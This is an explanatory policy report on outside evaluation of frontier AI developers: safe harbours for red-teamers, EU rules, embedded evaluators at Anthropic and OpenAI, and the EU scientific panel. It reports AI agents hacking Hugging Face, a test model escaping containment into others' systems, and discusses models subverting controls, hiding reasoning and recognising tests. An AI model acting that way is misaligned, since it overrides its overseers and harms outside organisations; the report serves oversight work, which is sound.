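In July 2023 several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) examined how seven companies treated outsiders who tried to do so. The researchers summarised the results in a later brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025).

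They reviewed each company's policies, access arrangements and enforcement processes for one system: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2, Cohere's Command, Inflection-1 and Midjourney v6. They compared the companies on 11 points, including whether researchers had a dedicated access programme, whether anyone independent reviewed applications, whether legal protection covered safety research, and whether suspended users were given reasons and could appeal. They also drew on their own experience of testing these systems, so they had first-hand knowledge of the obstacles and an interest in the outcome.

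None of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. When companies promised not to pursue researchers, the promise almost always covered traditional security work, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but not testing whether a model would help somebody build a cyberweapon. Meta kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Companies also mostly chose who could join their access programmes, which invites favouritism. Klyman and colleagues argue that some researchers avoid certain topics or keep quiet about flaws because they fear losing access. Their review of policies can explain why a researcher might be afraid, but it cannot measure how many studies that fear prevented.

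Researchers have asked companies for two protections. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow established practice for reporting flaws. In the United States, this would mainly limit companies' use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and of a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids getting around technical locks. The legal risk has some precedent. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

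The other protection is a technical safe harbour, under which companies would not suspend vetted researchers or limit their number of queries. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. Klyman and colleagues wanted lawmakers to impose these protections if companies refused to adopt them. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024.

To keep criminals from claiming legal protection as researchers, Klyman and colleagues would limit it to people who obey the law and report flaws responsibly, which a court could check afterwards. This would exclude criminals but leave honest researchers with some uncertainty, since they would learn for sure whether they were protected only after somebody challenged them. For account bans, Klyman and colleagues accept that a company may need to review researchers in advance, or at least when one complains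 of an unfair suspension. Either review would be slow if the company had few reviewers.

Some developers acted on the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its legal protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety. After the paper came out, Anthropic started a bug bounty for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics. Cohere allows adversarial attacks on its API if the researcher discloses flaws properly, but it makes no explicit legal promise. None of these measures provides the technical safe harbour, and the 2026 terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's credit programmes still allow the companies to suspend researchers.

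Public authorities have done less in the United States than in Europe. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the trustworthiness of AI from the copyright act's rule against bypassing technical locks. The EU's code of practice includes a promise not to retaliate against researchers, though the promise applies only to signatories.

### What signatories of the EU code promise

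The European Commission's code has separate terms for evaluators who test a model before release and for those who test it afterwards.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Those that the evaluation needs, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on the market for the risk in question, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
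| Depth | As appropriate: chain of thought, logits, activations and gradients | Chain of thought, where available, for both versions |
| Cost | No promise of free access | "Adequate free access" |
| Who qualifies | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security; they must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see | Independent evaluators who meet selection criteria that the developer publishes |
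| Use of evaluators' test data | The developer may not store or analyse it without express permission | The developer may use results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the tests without express permission |
| Retaliation | No specific promise | No legal or technical retaliation, on five conditions |
| Exceptions | A "similarly safe or safer" model, or no qualified evaluator found | A "similarly safe or safer" model |

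The protection from retaliation covers both testing and publication. To keep it, evaluators must:

- not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer allows it
- not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they do come across such data, collect only what they need, keep it private and delete it as soon as they legally can
- not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety
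- not use their findings to threaten anyone, although disclosure under rules agreed in advance does not count as a threat
- follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws

Under that procedure, the developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

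The exception for similarly safe models depends on a comparison with an older "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A substantially more capable model should therefore not qualify. However, the developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it to the AI Office rather than to the evaluators it leaves out.

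A developer can also release a model without prior outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that does this must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluators.

For academics, the code's terms for access after a model's release are better than those of the credit programmes, since they include free use of a version with few safeguards. But signatories promise this only to an "adequate number" of evaluators, a number the code doesn't specify, and each developer writes its own selection criteria. The promise not to retaliate is among the terms for these evaluators, so a researcher who tests the public chatbot without being selected can't safely rely on it. Klyman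 and colleagues wanted legal protection for anyone who acts in good faith, which would cover far more people.

### Vetted access under the Digital Services Act

Klyman and colleagues point to EU protections for research on social media as a precedent for AI. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers a right to data that the largest platforms and search engines hold. The main difference from the AI companies' programmes is that a public regulator chooses the researchers.

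The regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform is established. It checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, say who funds them and can keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce those risks, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to grant them.

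This procedure became usable only in late October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Researchers can also request data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, without going through the regulator. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not to general-purpose models as such. It can cover a chatbot if the Commission designates the chatbot, or a search service inside it, on that basis. Researchers might then obtain records of how people use the service, but they would be unlikely to get model weights or unreleased versions. The Act also uses "systemic risk" differently, to refer to harms such as illegal content and damage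 to elections or public health, so a study of loss of control would be hard to fit within it.

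## Evaluators working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's company for weeks or months, on terms the developer negotiates with a few evaluation organisations. The practice began in 2026 and spread quickly, but Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted quite different versions.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's raw chain of thought, and private information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that some of this information came from a detailed questionnaire METR had designed.

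METR assessed each company's use of AI as a whole, so the timing did not depend on any particular model's release. It tested the models itself and combined the results with published research and what the companies had told it. It then sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, the three parts of its conclusion about rogue deployments.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its private facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report covering all four companies. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considers this an improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

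The companies still had considerable power over the process. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot and METR would not disclose that it had. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced this and other choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and this account gives little reason to doubt them. But where METR doesn't criticise a particular company, readers can't infer that it found nothing to criticise.

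METR did most of this work from outside, by querying the models remotely. The exception was at Anthropic, where one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the pilot. Charnock and colleagues call the collaboration the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer.

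The second was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI and the investigators had originally planned only two of the six days on site. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They handed much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. Being on site made it easier to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to request a fuller set of transcripts. However, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the affected infrastructure, so even on site they could not see everything an employee could.

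### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should pace the development of the most advanced AI and announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

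The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains a weaker promise, to work with external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably keep it by hiring an auditor who tests its models remotely and never meets its engineers. Whether a company has kept its word may therefore depend on which promise it is judged against.

Evaluators soon published their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum is a coalition of twelve organisations, including METR. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On 18 September the Forum published an open letter signed by more than 100 people, a number that later passed 200. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The first three conditions below come from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), and the others from a summary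 in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The companies they evaluate do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
- **Different viewpoints.** Each company hosts several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
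- **Transparency.** Evaluators explain their methods, findings, access and terms, and the company helps them do so.
- **Equal access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
- **Access to the top.** Evaluators can speak to the board and other governing bodies.
- **Freedom to report.** Evaluators can publish their results without retaliation.

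*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the Forum's own members are independent, given their ties to the industry and to shared funders.

The equal-access condition is useful because nobody can list in advance every file an evaluator will need. If the contract promises the same access that an internal risk assessor has, an evaluator who can't open a folder can ask whether the internal assessor could. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same standard, and want the company to give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing any request.

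### From contract to report

The evaluator and the company first agree on the scope. Charnock and colleagues recommend that it include at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. These depend heavily on the company's systems and habits, which are hard for outsiders to reproduce.

OpenAI and Apollo Research both favour building evaluators' work around safety claims. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument, made up of such claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to check both the evidence and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles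 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's claims.

With this method, evaluators have a clear question to answer and readers know what would count as a failure. But the developer writes the claims, so they may not cover dangers it has not thought of. Charnock and colleagues therefore want embedded assessments to expand eventually from the initial three subjects to a wider range of the company's work.

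The parties also agree on how long the work will last. A fixed period makes staffing and costs predictable, but evaluators may not have time to investigate unexpected findings. A flexible period lets them finish, although the parties may disagree about when the work is done. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a review soon goes out of date. They particularly distrust one-off reviews at the developer's discretion, because a company may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects a good result.

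Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reasons to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could also use a right of approval to keep out a known critic. Approved evaluators receive company devices, a workspace and accounts. The accounts matter more than the workspace because they determine which models, records and message channels the evaluators can open.

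Evaluators then gather evidence from documents, people and systems. For example, a policy may require someone to review every serious alert within a day. An engineer may tell the evaluators that alerts pile up at weekends, and they can check the logs to see whether this happens. If the evaluators have permission, they can also send a harmless test alert and time the response.

Internal test reports may rest on weak tests, and employees may hold back in front of an outsider or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or interrupt other people's work. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect most assessments to combine all three kinds of evidence.

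The evaluators usually show their draft to the company, which can correct errors and, under most agreements, request redactions. OpenAI's principles also give a developer time to fix problems before publication. Charnock and colleagues want a detailed public report at least every three months, after which the company would publish its plan for acting on the recommendations. A named senior employee would be responsible for that response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

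Under Transluce's agreement, disagreements over access or redactions go first to a contact person at OpenAI and can then move up to its executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go straight to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its internal tools. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It can require redactions in certain categories, but it cannot veto METR's reports.

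On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes separate projects for the four organisations. For each project, OpenAI provides the models, code, data, documents and staff discussions that it and the evaluator agree are needed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
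| Access | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and open conversation with staff | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Who sets the questions | METR has a broad remit to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each evaluator agree on them in advance; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
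| Intended audience | The public, through METR's reports | The public for Apollo Research and Transluce; mainly OpenAI's own researchers for Goodfire |
| Right to end the arrangement | Anthropic hosts METR voluntarily, so its pledge is the main assurance that access will continue | OpenAI also takes part voluntarily, and Apollo Research's and Transluce's pilots end unless the parties agree to continue |

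In one of the four OpenAI projects, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding desired results. METR can sample versions of the model from that run, read records of what the model did during training and testing, and design its own experiments. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second project, which would assess OpenAI's monitoring.

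Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, but can publish results only about released ones. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems right, since Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The work may make those models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but this is not an independent check in the sense meant in the Forum's letter.

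Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom to investigate something unexpected. If an engineer mentions an incident over lunch, METR can look into it under its existing remit. An evaluator at OpenAI would probably have to ask the company to extend its access, and under Transluce's terms OpenAI decides whether to do so.

Broad access for evaluators does not guarantee that the public will learn much more. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a high-access study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely mainly on METR's judgement, though they still know more than they would if only Anthropic had seen the evidence.

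Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating a test is difficult in an embedded assessment, because another team would need access to the same internal systems, which may have changed by the time it arrived. Hosting two organisations at once would partly solve this. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

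### Four claims for Apollo Research to test

Apollo Research's project shows what a scoped assessment can and can't establish. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
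3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo Research will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved during training), along with relevant training data, test results and records of changes to the training. It will also provide monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, access to researchers, and computing power for Apollo Research's own tests.

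The first claim is about the tasks OpenAI trained the model on and the behaviour it rewarded. Evaluators would want to examine a random sample of training tasks to see whether a model could score well by cheating. If 1% of the tasks rewarded subversion, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At one in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 3%. Evaluators would also have to recognise a bad task when they saw one, and nobody knows how few bad tasks it takes to affect a model's behaviour.

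Checkpoints saved during training can help evaluators see which stretch of it to examine. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A behaviour can also become common and then disappear from view, perhaps because the model has stopped writing down the relevant reasoning. Someone who tested only the finished model would miss these changes.

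For the second claim, Apollo Research needs strong tests of its own as well as OpenAI's results, because a developer's tests can miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect it in "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model that readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A convincing assessment would therefore include realistic settings, long tasks, and checks on whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. Even then, a clean result would cover only the methods that the evaluators tried.

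The third claim is about what has already happened, so the evidence is in the records of internal use. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim, but proving it is much harder. Evaluators need to know which activity the monitoring covered, what it flagged and how staff dealt with those flags. They also need a random sample of activity that wasn't flagged. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, they could be fairly confident that attempts occurred in fewer than one transcript in 1,000. At a company with a million transcripts, nearly 1,000 could still contain attempts. AI systems can read far more transcripts than people can, but they may miss some attempts or raise false alarms, so people would have to check a sample of their classifications.

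The fourth claim affects how strong that result is. If a reader would recognise only half of all attempts, the same 3,000 clean transcripts would rule out only rates above about one in 500. Evaluators can estimate the share a reader would recognise by measuring how often written reasoning reveals subversion in models deliberately trained to attempt it. As with sandbagging, models that learned the behaviour on their own might hide it better. Evaluators should also check whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself, because this can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour.

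Under its contract, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. This is part of what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", the right to describe the conditions and limits of its own work. These disclosures help readers judge the reports, but they don't reveal the information OpenAI refused to confirm.

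### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

Critics argue that OpenAI promised employee-like access and delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This rule might well deter employees from raising concerns in confidence.

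Transluce, one of the four, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the whole programme. He notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the Accord but does not satisfy the pledge.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

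There is a reasonable case for starting with limited access. Neither side has much experience, and problems with vetting, equipment or publication will be easier to fix in a six-week project than in a permanent one. Charnock and colleagues accept that short, one-off reviews are useful for trying out new methods and building trust. A predictable cost may also persuade more companies to take part. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Six people can't examine everything OpenAI does, but they might answer some well-chosen questions properly in four months.

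These are good reasons for a first phase, but on the terms announced in November, OpenAI had not yet delivered what Altman promised. The reasons also don't explain every restriction. For example, letting evaluators talk to any employee who approaches them would need little extra equipment, though OpenAI might worry about what staff would reveal.

Transluce's project will be an early test of whether the access grows. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

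### How far evaluators resemble bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal bank regulator, keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. US nuclear regulators similarly keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

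The reasons for keeping examiners permanently inside large banks apply well to AI developers. A large bank is too complicated to understand from an annual visit, and examiners who stay can learn its systems and check whether it has fixed earlier problems. Developers change their models and internal tools at least as quickly as banks change their systems. The practical arrangements also suit developers. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide a secure office with workstations, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but not alter them.

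Bank supervision also shows the risk that embedded inspectors lose their independence. Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may start to see problems as the staff do, or hope for a job there. US law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior examiners taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors. OpenAI's rules also include cool-off periods. Rotation is harder in AI because there are so few experts, so Charnock et al. suggest that the embedded team's colleagues outside the developer could review its findings instead.

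Evaluators working inside AI companies lack the legal power that bank regulators have. American bank examiners can question officers under oath, and regulators can order a bank to change its practices. A bank can't choose examiners from a more agreeable regulator or end an examination because it dislikes the questions. In contrast, METR's right to see an Anthropic document comes from an agreement with Anthropic, and OpenAI can reject a person Transluce proposes. A contract may let an evaluator sue over a broken promise, but a non-profit that needs the company's cooperation for future work has good reason not to.

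Bank supervisors can also compare a bank with its competitors and with detailed rules, such as how much capital it must hold. METR now works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to make some comparisons, although it avoided them in its pilot. It has no equivalent of a capital requirement, because no regulator has specified how likely a model must be to subvert its developer before the company has to stop.

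METR and Apollo Research plan to publish their reports, which gives them one advantage over bank regulators, who generally keep their examination reports confidential. Publicity can put pressure on a company even though the evaluators can't give it orders. It works best if outsiders can understand the finding and the company cares how they react, and neither is certain in a technical dispute about training.

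Charnock and colleagues propose that, as embedded assessments mature, evaluators should be able to take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body if other safeguards have failed. This would bring the arrangement closer to the one in banking, if the government body had the power to act on those concerns.

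## How scientific panels and government institutes obtain company information

Embedded evaluators depend on contracts, but the European Commission has the legal power to order AI developers to hand over documents or give access to a model, and it can fine those that refuse. The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can't give such orders, but it can ask the Commission to act. Most other public bodies, including the United Nations' panel on AI and the British and American testing institutes, rely on what companies agree to share.

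### The EU panel's powers

In its ordinary advisory work under Article 68 of the AI Act, the panel helps the AI Office decide which models carry systemic risk and develop ways to test them, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. National authorities can also ask for its help. The advice isn't binding, and giving it doesn't entitle members to see company documents.

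Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. It may also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which gives the developer further duties. Suspicion is a fairly low standard, so the panel could base an alert entirely on public research.

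Panel members who want internal evidence from a developer can ask the Commission to request it under Article 91(3). The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission "may" send the request, so it can also decline.

Finally, panel members can help to test a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can do so either when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, including panel members, whom it can choose without a further selection procedure.

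These experts could get access to everything the developer's own employees can access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mentions model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, so the company can't learn the test questions and prepare for them.

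A developer can object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto one, whereas in Transluce's project at OpenAI the company approves each person. However, the regulation's list covers only the model and the systems around it and does not mention interviews with staff, which have been an important source for METR.

### What developers must supply

The Commission can request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep. For every general-purpose model, these include technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results. For models with systemic risk, they also cover risk assessments, serious incidents and security. The Commission can also request any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. Each request must state its purpose, the information required and the deadline.

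A developer that refuses information or access, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The 7% maximum reported in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, is the Act's limit for prohibited uses of AI.

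In urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before this procedure ends.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to report serious incidents without being asked, within two to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

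### Twenty votes to ask, 31 to warn

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the scientific panel works. At least 20 of its 60 members (one third) must authorise a request for information, and at least 31 (a simple majority) must support an alert. The European Commission set the higher threshold for alerts because of their possible consequences for the developer.

Both thresholds are based on the panel's full membership, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If ten members stood aside because of a conflict of interest, supporters of an alert would apparently still need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. The panel's rules of procedure can provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. That could help with uncontroversial decisions, but an alert about a major company's model is unlikely to be uncontroversial.

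The Commission pays panel members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests. Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for this, so a member who wants to persuade 30 colleagues may have to prepare the case unpaid.

### From a suspicion to a reply

Suppose a panel member who specialises in computer security reads two academic papers in which a released model broke into simulated power-station controls. The developer says in its public summary that its safeguards block such requests. The panel member wants to see the developer's results for the helpful-only version, which would show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

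The member could begin with a public hearing. If three members ask for one, the chair can have the panel's secretariat organise it, but the developer doesn't have to attend or reveal anything. For a formal request, the panel needs a member to lead the task as rapporteur. The Commission appoints the rapporteur and up to two contributors in consultation with the chair. The regulation is not entirely clear about how this works when members start a task themselves.

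The rapporteur must explain why the task is impossible without the information and why a smaller request would not be enough. The calendar below is invented except for the legal time limits.

| Day | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The member raises the concern | None |
| 15 | The Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors | None |
| 25 | Twenty members authorise the request | None |
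| 26 | The AI Office receives the request | None |
| 33 | The AI Office asks the rapporteur for more detail | It may do so at any time before it decides |
| 36 | The rapporteur supplies it, which completes the request | None |
| 50 | The AI Office agrees that the request is justified | Two weeks from the complete request |
| 57 | The Commission sends the request to the developer | None |
| 87 | The developer replies | The Commission chooses; here, 30 days |
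| 92 | The rapporteur and contributors read the reply | None |
| 102 | Thirty-one members vote for an alert, and the panel sends it | None |
| 116 | The AI Office decides what to do about the alert | Two weeks from the complete alert |

The process takes almost four months, even though the AI Office meets both of its two-week deadlines. Each deadline starts only when the file is complete, and a question from the AI Office makes the file incomplete again. The regulation gives the panel no remedy if the AI Office is late.

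The AI Office can say no at several points. It can find the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but must then give reasons. It "may" prepare a request that it considers justified, but the wording doesn't oblige it to. Once the developer has replied, the AI Office can still keep the material from the rapporteur if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. It can also close an alert without taking any measures. As one check on these decisions, the AI Office must regularly tell the member states' board which information requests it received and how it decided them.

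Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the developer's reply, and they must keep it confidential. For an alert to pass the vote on day 102, at least 28 other members would have to support it partly on the word of these three. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes the strongest evidence hard to use in the panel's most important decision.

The member could instead seek an alert straight away, based on the two papers. If 31 members agreed by day 15, the AI Office would have until day 29 to respond, provided it asked no questions. The Commission could then use all its investigative powers, including testing the helpful-only model. This route seems better for a danger that outsiders can already demonstrate. A request for information makes more sense when members have a specific question and fewer than 31 of them are worried.

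### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and at least 48 must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Most work at universities. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the members' nominee for chair and Nicolas Moës for vice-chair.

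The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model that Anthropic was testing had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In late August the Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese ones, about safety, security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that this was the first time the Commission had used its new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

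OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

On 9 October Virkkunen attended a special meeting of the panel, where members discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. It also asked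 about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Members could get their questions to a developer more quickly this way than through a request under Article 91(3), and there is no sign that this route required 20 votes. But the regulation's rules on access cover only information that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf, so members who suggest a question for the AI Office's own request have no clear right to read the answer.

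The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions, and members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the press had reported a qualified alert. The panel could have sent one confidentially, since the regulation does not expressly require anyone to publish alerts, but nothing in the Commission's account of the November meeting suggests that it did. An alert about the summer's incidents might have added little, because the AI Office was already investigating them.

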